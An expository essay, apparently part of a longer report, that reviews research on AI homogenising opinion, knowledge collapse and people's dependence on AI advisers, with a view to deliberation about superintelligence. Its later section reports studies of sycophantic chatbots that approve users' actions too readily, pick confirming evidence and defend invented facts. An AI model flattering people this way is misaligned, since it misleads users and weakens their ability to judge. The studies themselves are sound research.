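The best direct test found no sign that conversations with AI make opinions more alike. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans spend about ten minutes discussing policy proposals with one of six leading models, or chatting about travel as a control. More than half of the 65 proposals were about how AI chatbots should behave. Among people who discussed the proposals, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). In earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with each other and with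 experts, the spread fell by 0.13.

In this experiment, talking to people made opinions more alike, but talking to models did not. That counts against any simple claim that AI flattens opinion, at least after one conversation, but it does not rule out correlated error. If everyone moves one point in the same direction, the spread of opinion stays the same, but the whole public acquires a shared error or a shared improvement. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models shifted average opinion in very similar ways. The shifts also resembled those in the deliberative polls, which suggests that much of the influence was benign. But if the models were wrong about something, using six of them instead of one would have given little protection.

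### The lock-in hypothesis

Models can also learn from people they have already influenced, which a single conversation doesn't show. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs from what they write and repeats them to its users. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model is then trained on their more confident statements.

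The error is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a hundred people each slightly suspect that a certain safety method works. A model pools their views into a report that informed opinion favours the method. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although it includes their own suspicion. They then tell the model that they are fairly sure the method works, even though nobody has run a new test.

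Qiu and colleagues give a condition for when this feedback entrenches a false belief. Their setup has one model and N − 1 users who all keep making noisy but unbiased observations of some quantity. The model weights each user's belief by λ₁, and each user weights the model's by λ₂, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but above 1 the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value. With a hundred users, this happens even when both weights are just over 0.1, meaning that users discount the model's confidence almost tenfold.

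"Wrong" here means any value that is not exactly right. The early observations are unbiased, so a large group might get stuck very close to the truth. The more serious result is that later evidence stops making a difference. That would be especially harmful for deliberation about superintelligence, because the most informative tests will probably come late, when developers have systems close to superintelligence. The model also assumes that users never talk to each other and that the AI has no evidence of its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking or independent AI research would weaken the loop.

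They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on topics such as population decline. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' views, and then revised their opinions. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can shift opinions without any new facts, but it is weak evidence about people because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority. Agents that run on a language model also tend to drift towards that model's default positions in debate, so the loop may not have caused all of the convergence.

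Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured the distance in the tree between two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages. They were most interested in concepts from morality, politics and religion.

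On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, though across all subjects it fell for both. The researchers suggest that variety may rise where people discover more uses for a model. They also checked whether the trend bent when the site switched to a new version of a model, because a new version would include more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study, but other measures gave mixed results for one of them, a GPT-3.5 update. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two significantly.

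These drops are consistent with a feedback loop but don't prove that one exists. People may use a new version for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is a poor record of what they believe. Qiu and colleagues write that they do not yet know why the drops occurred. The companies that run chatbots could find out much more, since they can randomly assign users to different versions and follow them for years.

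### Many models, or one that learns more slowly

If a shared source causes homogenization, adding more sources may reduce it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this on models alone. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies wrote new text, which they mixed and divided among the copies as training material for the next round. Hodel and West repeated this ten times and measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

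One model with all the data did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly as it trained on its own output. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. Sixteen started badly because each had little training data, but they improved over time, and with a larger type of model sixteen became the best number. Adding 10% genuine text in each round helped the single model most but did not change the basic pattern. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model gains little from text that resembles what it has already learned, while another model's text may contain something it has lost.

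Variety helps more the longer the recycling goes on, which is relevant to a twenty-year delay. But the result comes from models that are tiny by today's standards, and it measures how well they predict text, not the range or truth of claims. A decline in models also differs from knowledge collapse, in which people stop doing the learning that renews what a society knows. The models stayed useful to each other because they had learnt from different texts, so sixteen companies that all train on the same internet might not provide the same protection.

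Research on groups of scientists shows that variety can also have drawbacks. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated a hundred researchers who each made 20 yes-or-no choices, such as which method or which test subjects to use. The value of each choice depended on several others. Researchers could experiment, copy a successful colleague, or ask an AI adviser that covered ten of the choices and gave everyone the same recommendation, which was to do whatever the current best performer was doing.

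The adviser reduced variety in every setting, by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on the problem. When the ten choices it covered had little to do with the other ten, moderate use improved results, so the researchers were converging on something good. When the two sets of choices were closely linked, advice that suited the leader did not suit the others, and heavy use left the group worse off than it would have been without AI. Skilled groups often gained early and lost later, because they settled on a decent solution before finding a better one.

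Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, the adviser picked at random from the top tenth of performers, which helped only where the two halves were largely separate. In the other, it suggested the best single change for each researcher's own situation. This helped much more widely, and at low rates of use it sometimes even increased variety. Results improved further when researchers spent their own effort on the choices the AI did not cover. But people making decisions about superintelligence can't tell at once whether a suggestion has worked, as the simulated researchers could, and their advisers can't predict the effects of each change perfectly, as the simulated personal adviser did.

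Those decisions also seem closely linked. Whether a control method is good enough depends on who will inspect it, whether rival countries are using the same method, and whether the system's authority can be withdrawn. Advice that suits a country with strong courts may be dangerous for one without them.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, put people and AI into one model and asked how fast the AI should learn from the public. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of people they listen to. An AI system pools everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back. In each period its answer is

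a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

where a(t) is its previous answer, m(t) is a weighted average of what people now believe, and a low ρ means fast updating. The researchers compare the belief on which everyone finally settles with the plain average of all the original evidence. The smaller the difference, the better society has learnt.

They then divide society into a majority and a minority, each listening mainly to its own side. If the AI updates too fast, essentially no way of weighting the two groups improves learning across all plausible patterns of contact and AI use. With slower updating, some weightings do. A fast system keeps absorbing beliefs that the majority's internal conversation and the AI itself have already distorted. Fast AI does not always make learning worse, but a developer who does not know exactly how society is connected cannot be confident that it will make learning better.

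In this model, giving the majority too much weight in training always harms learning when both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority is two thirds of the population, learning is sure to suffer once the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight. When reliance on the AI is low, giving the minority extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separate, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and fails if they hardly talk.

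Suppose one group has first-hand evidence about hospitals and another about factories, and each subject has its own local AI system that learns only from the informed group. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that society then learns more about both subjects than it would without AI. If one global system replaces the local ones, learning gets worse on at least one subject.

Much of this follows from the definitions of the local and global systems. The local systems learn from exactly the right people, and those people rely on them more than outsiders do. The global system has to give each group the same weight on every subject, whereas a good language model could learn to give more weight to nurses on hospitals and to engineers on factories. The theorem therefore applies less to one company serving everyone than to one company that cannot tell who knows what. It is harder to tell who knows about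 superintelligence than who knows about hospitals, because nobody has much of a track record on superintelligence.

### From less variety to worse decisions

Suppose the argument that a superintelligent system is safe has a serious flaw, and only one source in a hundred mentions it. If a thousand people each read a different source chosen at random, about ten will learn of the flaw, and at least one almost certainly will. If they all ask a model that took its account from one of these sources, chosen at random, and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody will learn of it. Each person's chance is 1% in both cases, so no survey of individuals would reveal the loss.

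The example also shows when sameness is worth accepting. If ten inspectors make the decision and consult separate sources, the chance that at least one of them reads about the flaw is only about 10%. They would do far better with a shared AI adviser that finds it half the time, and slightly better still using both, which raises the chance to about 55%.

After someone finds the flaw, someone still has to recognise that it matters, and others have to listen. A society with many different opinions and no trusted way to compare them might do worse than one with fewer opinions and a good public inquiry.

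The evidence that model text leads to bad decisions is therefore much stronger for some steps than for others. There is good evidence that models draw on a narrower range of claims than the web does, though the gap has been closing. Some experiments show that people who work with the same model produce more similar ideas. There is little evidence so far that ordinary use makes opinions more alike, and none that covers decades. The claim that this loss of variety would worsen a decision about superintelligence is an inference from theory. It is reasonable where evidence is scarce and the parts of the question depend on each other, but Wright and colleagues largely studied well-documented people, events and controversies. A similar count of what models say about controlling superintelligence, compared with what specialists have published, would be a more direct and fairly inexpensive test.

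A society might also choose some sameness. Sourati and colleagues accept that variety has drawbacks, because people who share few terms and assumptions find it hard to coordinate. Governments negotiating a limit on superintelligence would need to agree on what a safety test measures. If they all relied on one model's explanation, they might reach a treaty sooner, but anything the model left out would be missing from the treaty too.

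## The stock of shared knowledge: why good AI advice could deplete it

Much of what a society knows is a by-product of people solving their own problems. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, and a nurse spends an hour working out why. The patient benefits, and the nurse learns one way such systems fail and tells colleagues or the manufacturer. If a better AI system had given the right dose, the patient would have done just as well, but nobody would have learned how the first system failed.

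The nurse has little reason to mind, because nearly all the benefit of the general lesson goes to strangers. But if millions of people save themselves such hours, the stock of shared knowledge may shrink even as each of them gets better advice. Knowledge collapse is a lasting decline of this kind. It could happen even where people still encounter a wide variety of claims, if few of those claims are based on recent investigation.

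### Peterson's model

The term comes from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), where it has a slightly different meaning. Peterson used it to describe a progressive narrowing of both the information people can get and what they think is worth looking for. Knowledge that nobody looks for is lost for practical purposes, even if every document containing it survives.

Peterson simulated 25 people learning about a "truth" shaped like a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round a person could pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples made up the public's picture of the truth. When AI samples were 20% cheaper, that picture ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as it did with no discount.

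People in the simulation could partly protect themselves. Rare knowledge became more valuable as it grew scarcer, and those who noticed this quickly sought it out again. The result also depends on how narrow the AI is. In the main version, the AI leaves out more than 40% of the distribution of ideas. When Peterson had it leave out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, there was hardly any effect.

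Without generational turnover, the public lost the rare ideas, but the loss did not grow over time. It did grow when each new generation assumed that what the public already knew was all there was to know. This is a reason to take a twenty-year delay seriously, since many voters in 2045 would never have seen the wider range of ideas.

### Advice that leaves nothing behind

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, express the argument about by-products mathematically. Their model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as what a bond is or how a class of drugs works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk an investor can bear or what symptoms a patient has, concerns one person's situation.

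Each person has to estimate both, and an estimate counts as good if it falls within one unit of the truth. General and context-specific knowledge are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues go further and assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

The same effort to learn produces both general and context-specific knowledge. People choose how much effort to make by weighing how hard it is against the benefit to themselves, which comes entirely from the context-specific knowledge. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so they ignore it.

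AI then supplies only context-specific advice. The more accurate that advice is, the less people gain from working things out themselves, and the less effort they make. General knowledge has the opposite effect. Someone who understands medicine gains more from examining a patient closely, so people in a well-informed society have more reason to learn.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

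1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

X(t) is the precision of public knowledge in period t, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. E(t) is the total learning effort of everyone who shares what they find, and λ is the precision that each unit of effort adds. Taking 1 over the new total precision turns it back into variance. Σ² is the variance added each period by changes in the world, such as new diseases. The accuracy of AI affects public knowledge only by reducing E(t), since it does not appear in the equation itself.

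### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and a period could be a year or a decade. Suppose the variance of public knowledge starts at 0.25, so its precision is 4, and the world's drift adds 0.1 to the variance each period. If all human learning stops, the variance grows by that full amount every period.

| Periods without new learning | Variance of the error | Chance that public knowledge is within one unit of the truth |
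|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 20 | 2.25 | 50% |

In this example, people keep everything they knew at the start, but that knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes, so better archives would not help.

People must add 2.67 units of precision each period to hold public knowledge steady at 95%, because 1/(4 + 2.67) + 0.1 = 0.25. If they permanently added only half as much, the chance would settle at about 92%, and with a tenth as much, at about 78%. A society can lose much of its learning and still know a good deal, as long as the remaining learning continues. Public knowledge collapses only if its decline leads people to learn even less.

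### When the decline feeds itself

The feedback exists in every version of the model because people gain less from learning when general knowledge is poor. Whether it ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the payoff from learning falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues find a critical value of 4.

The number comes from comparing how quickly the learning needed to maintain public knowledge and the effort people put into learning fall as that knowledge declines. When public knowledge is already very poor, halving it cuts the learning needed to a quarter, but also makes learning less rewarding. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to half, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

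When the elasticity is below 4, public knowledge has two steady states, or levels at which it can remain constant. One is zero, but any society with some knowledge moves towards the other, higher level. As AI becomes more accurate, that higher level falls gradually.

Above 4, zero becomes a stable level of knowledge. As long as AI is not too accurate, a high level is also stable, and a tipping point lies between the two. A society above the tipping point returns to the high level, and one below it slides to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Once accuracy passes a certain threshold, the high level disappears and every society ends at zero, however much it knew at the start. Public knowledge may still look healthy shortly before the threshold, because the high level does not shrink gradually to zero before it disappears.

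An elasticity of 4 is high. Most estimates of how working hours respond to wages are below 1, though people probably stop looking things up more readily than they stop working. Collapse can happen at a lower elasticity if people stop sharing sooner than they stop learning, as when a programmer still fixes difficult bugs but no longer writes up the solutions. An extension of the model implies that an elasticity above 2 is enough if public contributions are proportional to the square of effort.

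In all these versions, good advice helps people at first, but past some level of accuracy, the gradual loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit, even when elasticity is low. This result depends heavily on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right pill recovers without knowing any pharmacology, provided that someone or something got the pharmacology right. Public knowledge in the model includes whatever people can look up online or get from ordinary AI tools, so it could remain high even if few people knew it themselves.

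The assumption is more plausible for deliberation. An AI adviser might correctly tell a voter which proposal for controlling superintelligence best suits that voter's interests. Without some general understanding, the voter could follow the advice but not explain it to someone who had been advised differently.

### Pooling, capping and pausing

Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling always helps, because when more people share what they learn, the same effort adds more to public knowledge, which gives people more reason to learn. But each tenfold increase in pooling raises the accuracy threshold by only about the same amount, so pooling could fall behind rapidly improving AI.

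Pooling knowledge also requires that people contribute something new. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person may write an article whose substance comes from a chatbot. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag it, and readers would mistake it for an independent contribution. A public forum could therefore grow while the amount of new knowledge in it falls. A single global AI system that pools everyone's beliefs may also lose track of who knows what.

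In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer doubts that markets will pool knowledge, arguing that businesses can sell personal predictions but earn little from checking and repeating other people's work. Fetzer wants universities and public agencies to keep shared records that anyone can audit, and to reward people for verifying claims as well as making new ones.

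The second remedy is to cap accuracy by requiring AI companies to add random errors to personal advice, so that people still have a reason to think for themselves. The cap would be hard to set well. When collapse is a trap and pooling is very good, the best level of accuracy is at least 80% of the level that causes complete collapse. Nobody has measured where that threshold lies, and a regulator who aimed for the best level but overshot by a quarter would go past it.

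A cap on the quality of AI advice would be even harder to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to verify a common limit. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, and prefer better pooling of knowledge. A cap would also give some patients worse advice now so that other people could benefit years later, and most voters would probably reject that.

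If a society has already lost much of its knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary moratorium on personal AI advice, followed by a cap. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which issued their paper, describes this two-stage policy as generally necessary, but in the paper a society with enough knowledge can skip the moratorium. A society whose knowledge has fallen below the tipping point that would exist even without AI cannot recover this way. A moratorium in the 2040s might therefore come too late, and it would take advice away from people with the least practice in doing without it.

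### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related puzzle. Some members of a population put effort into finding out for themselves what works, while others simply copy them. Copying spreads because it is easier. But the world changes, and copied knowledge goes out of date unless someone keeps checking what works. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than those who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

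*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies this to language models that learn from what people write. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 and finding it out takes effort worth 30. People who find out for themselves are left with 70, so others will ask a free AI system whenever it is right more than 70% of the time. As more people ask, less of the next model's training text comes from people who checked the facts. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, when people are no better off than they were before AI. If 5% of facts change between one model and the next, about 12% of the training text must still come from people who found things out to keep accuracy at that level.

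When some people find learning harder than others, those who find it hardest do gain. But the AI's accuracy still depends on how hard learning is for the people who are undecided between learning and asking the AI. In Le's model, then, AI is least reliable on the questions that are hardest to investigate, which would include questions about superintelligence.

Le also trained a small language model on texts about 2,000 fictional people who moved between cities. In each generation, 30% of the text was fresh and the rest came from the previous model. When 40% of people moved between generations, models that built on their predecessors' training gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models that learned only from fresh text. Language models can therefore pass on stale facts in the way Rogers' theory predicts, but Le has not tested the part about human behaviour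 on real users.

Easy checking offers a way out of the paradox. Suppose checking an answer reduces a person's payoff by 5, while finding it out reduces it by 30. People who check first and investigate only when the check fails end up with about 93 on average. What they then write is correct, so the next model improves too. According to Le, *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) also found that the paradox breaks when people relearn after a bad answer. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) resolved it in simulations by directing people to the most suitable of several AI systems that had learned from different groups.

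This supports the optimists' claim that easier testing could improve what a society knows, but the benefit depends on how easy testing becomes. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile once its cost reaches 21. A reader can check a quotation in a minute, but checking whether a superintelligent system would stay under control might take nearly as much work as the original research.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a harsher conclusion. In their model, pairs of people share the benefit of joint work, and AI gets worse as more people use it, because it trains on its own output. A person who uses AI saves effort, but the loss from poorer work falls partly on their partner. AI helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do. But if people would have done a task without AI, and AI gets so bad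 that some of them go back to doing it by hand, everyone ends up worse off than if AI had never existed.

Baumann and colleagues add that the damage can spread through habit, because people who use AI for routine tasks start using it for important ones. Their result depends on AI work being no better than human work and getting worse the more it is used. So far, language models have improved while their use has grown greatly.

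### Who would keep learning anyway

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the cultural critic Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the Acemoglu model is alike. Robbins draws on anthropological research holding that women past childbearing helped human societies survive by providing for the young and passing on what they knew. Experienced people today may likewise teach and correct others out of care for them or for their profession, and better personal advice does not remove that motive. Even a few such people would add to public knowledge however little everyone else learned, so it could no longer get stuck at zero.

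The mathematics supports Robbins on this point. In the worked example, people who supplied a tenth of the necessary learning would keep public knowledge at about 78%, but only if they kept learning new things themselves. If they taught only what they already knew, they would preserve old knowledge while the world changed, and the chance would fall to 50%. Robbins envisions a more active role for senior practitioners, who would audit AI output and turn the failures they find into new standards.

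Many people who trained before chatbots would still be of working age in the 2040s. Someone who was 30 when ChatGPT appeared would be 53 in 2045. The supply of later experts is less certain, because beginners often learn by doing the simple tasks that AI takes over first.

The blogger neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, objects more broadly that people also learn out of curiosity, love of a craft, and the wish to impress others. Chess supports this view, since millions of people still study it even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But people's curiosity does not depend on what their society most needs them to know. Far fewer people study reactor inspection reports for pleasure, and records of AI safety tests may be just as unappealing.

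Kallel and El Louadi therefore expect elasticity to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have to keep up their knowledge because of licences, legal liability and reputation, whereas someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning as soon as AI can fix it. They consider elasticity the most important thing to measure, and suggest comparing public contributions in firms that adopted AI assistants at different times. Until someone does this, the model shows how knowledge could collapse but not how likely that is.

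They also point to earlier false alarms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics had similar fears about printing and the internet. Yet writing and printing greatly increased what societies knew. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results. The earlier false alarms are a reason to doubt the warning about AI, but they can't show that it is wrong.

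### Discoveries that few people understand

The main Acemoglu model leaves out AI that itself discovers general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are now available to every biologist. AI can also help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report. Each hour of human effort then adds more to the stock of shared knowledge.

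Acemoglu and colleagues cover part of this in an extension that adds a fixed amount of new precision each period, produced by AI without human effort. Public knowledge then can't fall to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In the worked example, AI that contributed 2.67 units a period would keep public knowledge at 95% even if all human learning stopped. They think such contributions are most realistic where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Elsewhere, AI may largely recycle what it has already learned.

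AI now adds important general knowledge, at least in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic computation that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

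An engineer can use a checked theorem without understanding why it is true, but public deliberation needs more than a checked proof. Suppose that in 2045 an AI system produces a checked proof that a superintelligent system will always obey an order to shut down. The proof establishes only that this follows from certain definitions and assumptions. People still have to judge whether "obey" means the same thing in the proof as it does to them, and whether the assumptions describe the actual machine. At least some people independent of the developer have to make these judgments and explain any doubts to the rest.

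AI could also explain its discoveries patiently and at any level, which might give people a better general understanding than they have ever had. But people would have to want the explanations, and good personal advice gives them less practical reason to, so a society could have more correct results than ever before while fewer people are able to discuss them.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people stop contributing to public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly totals.

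| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT appears) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The totals leave out deleted questions, and moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall was probably steeper than they show. Over roughly the same period, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

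AI did not cause all of Stack Overflow's decline. Monthly questions had already fallen by almost half between 2014 and the arrival of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites long-standing complaints about hostile moderation. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, no reply or unexplained negative scores. But the site still received more than 1.3 million questions a year through 2022, and monthly questions have since fallen by 99%.

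Kallel and El Louadi also describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. It found that Stack Overflow declined by about a quarter relative to these within six months of ChatGPT's release. This comparison is better evidence than the monthly totals that AI was responsible, though it covers only the beginning of the fall.

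How much the public loses depends on which questions and people have gone. If AI answers the thousandth request for help with the same error message, the public loses nothing. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* suggests that sites like Stack Overflow may become smaller but more specialised as routine questions move to AI. But Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most highly rated were disproportionately likely to leave, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). A specialised site needs those contributors most, and with fewer than a thousand questions now asked each month, many of the difficult ones have probably gone too.

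Something similar may be happening to Wikipedia. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The drop in writing is more serious than the drop in reading, because articles go out of date without new edits, while people who read less may still get the same facts elsewhere.

These figures measure how much people contribute, and the stock of knowledge may not follow the same trend. Stack Overflow's old answers are still online. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people have changed how they get knowledge, but that the knowledge hasn't disappeared. Programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, which outside researchers can't see.

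Kallel and El Louadi expect that if a field passed the point of collapse, its AI advice would eventually get worse because the systems would run out of fresh human knowledge. In the Acemoglu model, the advice stays as accurate but becomes less useful. Neither has happened in programming so far. AI systems have become far better at writing code while Stack Overflow emptied. But programming is an unusually favourable case, because an AI system can quickly test its code by running it, while advice about superintelligence can't be tested that way.

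Even if knowledge has only moved from public answers to private chat logs, it matters who can use it. Anyone, including critics and rival companies, can use a public answer, but a chat log belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. If nurses, programmers and teachers talk to AI systems to work out how other AI systems fail, the fullest record of those failures may end up with the companies that want permission to build the next system.

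## Dependence on AI advisers, including for advice about AI

People cannot check most of what they believe, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that believing things without checking them is often rational. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. If each had insisted on checking everyone else's reasoning, the paper would not exist. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something simply because they have good reason to think that someone else does, and that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational.

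Epistemic dependence means relying on a source whose reasons one cannot check, as a patient relies on a radiologist. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's work on this dependence and ask what would justify the same trust in AI. They require an AI to have demonstrated competence, make claims that outsiders can test and refute, and show intellectual virtues such as honesty. They work at Google, and this standard would apply to its Gemini models.

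Suppose a member of parliament in 2045 asks an AI adviser whether a company's safety report on a superintelligent system is sound. Deference is warranted if the adviser has a good record on similar reports and the member knows it. The member is over-reliant if they would accept the answer just as readily from an adviser with a bad record. If nobody on the member's staff can assess a safety report any more, the office has lost the skill to check the adviser's answer.

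Losing a skill can be harmless. Few people can work out a square root by hand, but calculators are reliable and easy to check. People can also rely too much on a tool while keeping their skill, like a doctor who could spot a tumour but barely looks at a scan that the software has marked as clear. Lost skill and over-reliance are most dangerous together, because then people trust a bad adviser and nobody can tell that it is bad.

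### Vigilance, fluency and flattery

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that humans could not have come to rely so heavily on communication without some defence against liars and fools. People judge both the source and the message, which they compare with what they already know. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

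Fluent AI makes a source's competence harder to judge. A person usually needs some knowledge to give a clear, detailed and confident explanation, but a language model can write just as well when it is wrong. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, notes that models sound just as confident when they invent facts, and sometimes defend them when a user objects. Models now invent facts less often, but this also gives users less practice at catching the errors.

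People can still check an AI's answers in their own field against what they already know. But Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that people who catch a model's mistakes on subjects they know may keep trusting it on subjects they don't. A lawyer who finds errors in a chatbot's account of contract law has reason to doubt its account of AI safety too.

People who treat a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident if the chatbot tends to agree with everyone. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. If one always repeats the other's answer, that figure stays at 70%.

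*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 chatbot models and found that, on general requests for personal advice, they approved of users' actions 47% more than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, they found the writer not at fault in 51% of these cases.

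Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. After talking to a flattering version, people rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends, than after talking to a version that did not flatter. Yet they rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly and trusted it more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar preference. After discussions of three or four exchanges, people gave an ordinary assistant an average trust rating of 4.26, compared with 3.73 for one designed to be objective.

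A chatbot can also flatter people by choosing evidence that fits their beliefs, which can make them surer of a mistake without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two". The example 8, 10, 12 fits both, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart, while 3, 7, 20 would show that the guess is too narrow. An unmodified chatbot behaved much like one instructed to give examples that fit the user's guess. Users' confidence rose by about five points over three rounds.

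Friends and colleagues may correct some of this by disagreeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Flattering AI made people feel good at the time but did not increase their intellectual humility. If it also makes conversations with other people feel harder, as the title suggests, people may have fewer of the conversations that could correct them. But three weeks is too short to show whether people tire of flattery or come to expect it. The studies also concerned personal dilemmas, where people may want reassurance more than they do on public policy.

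### Trust in advisers that keep getting it wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students were told the correct answer after each discussion.

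In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and felt most sure about, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who held full conversations with it, these shares gave up their correct answer:

| | Model was right on the first four questions | Model was wrong on the first four questions |
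|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how often students followed its advice. In an earlier experiment, which used questions on which students felt unsure, they followed it about 90% of the time regardless of its record. When asked afterwards, students said that the always-wrong model had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they had followed its advice just as often.

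Feedback let students discount a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a wrong answer from an adviser with a good record. Of those who had seen the model answer four questions correctly, two thirds then let it talk them out of an answer they had known to a fifth question. By 2045, people may have had twenty years of good AI advice on taxes, medicines and school essays. That record would be a good reason to trust AI on similar questions but only weak evidence that its advice about superintelligence was sound, and people might not make that distinction.

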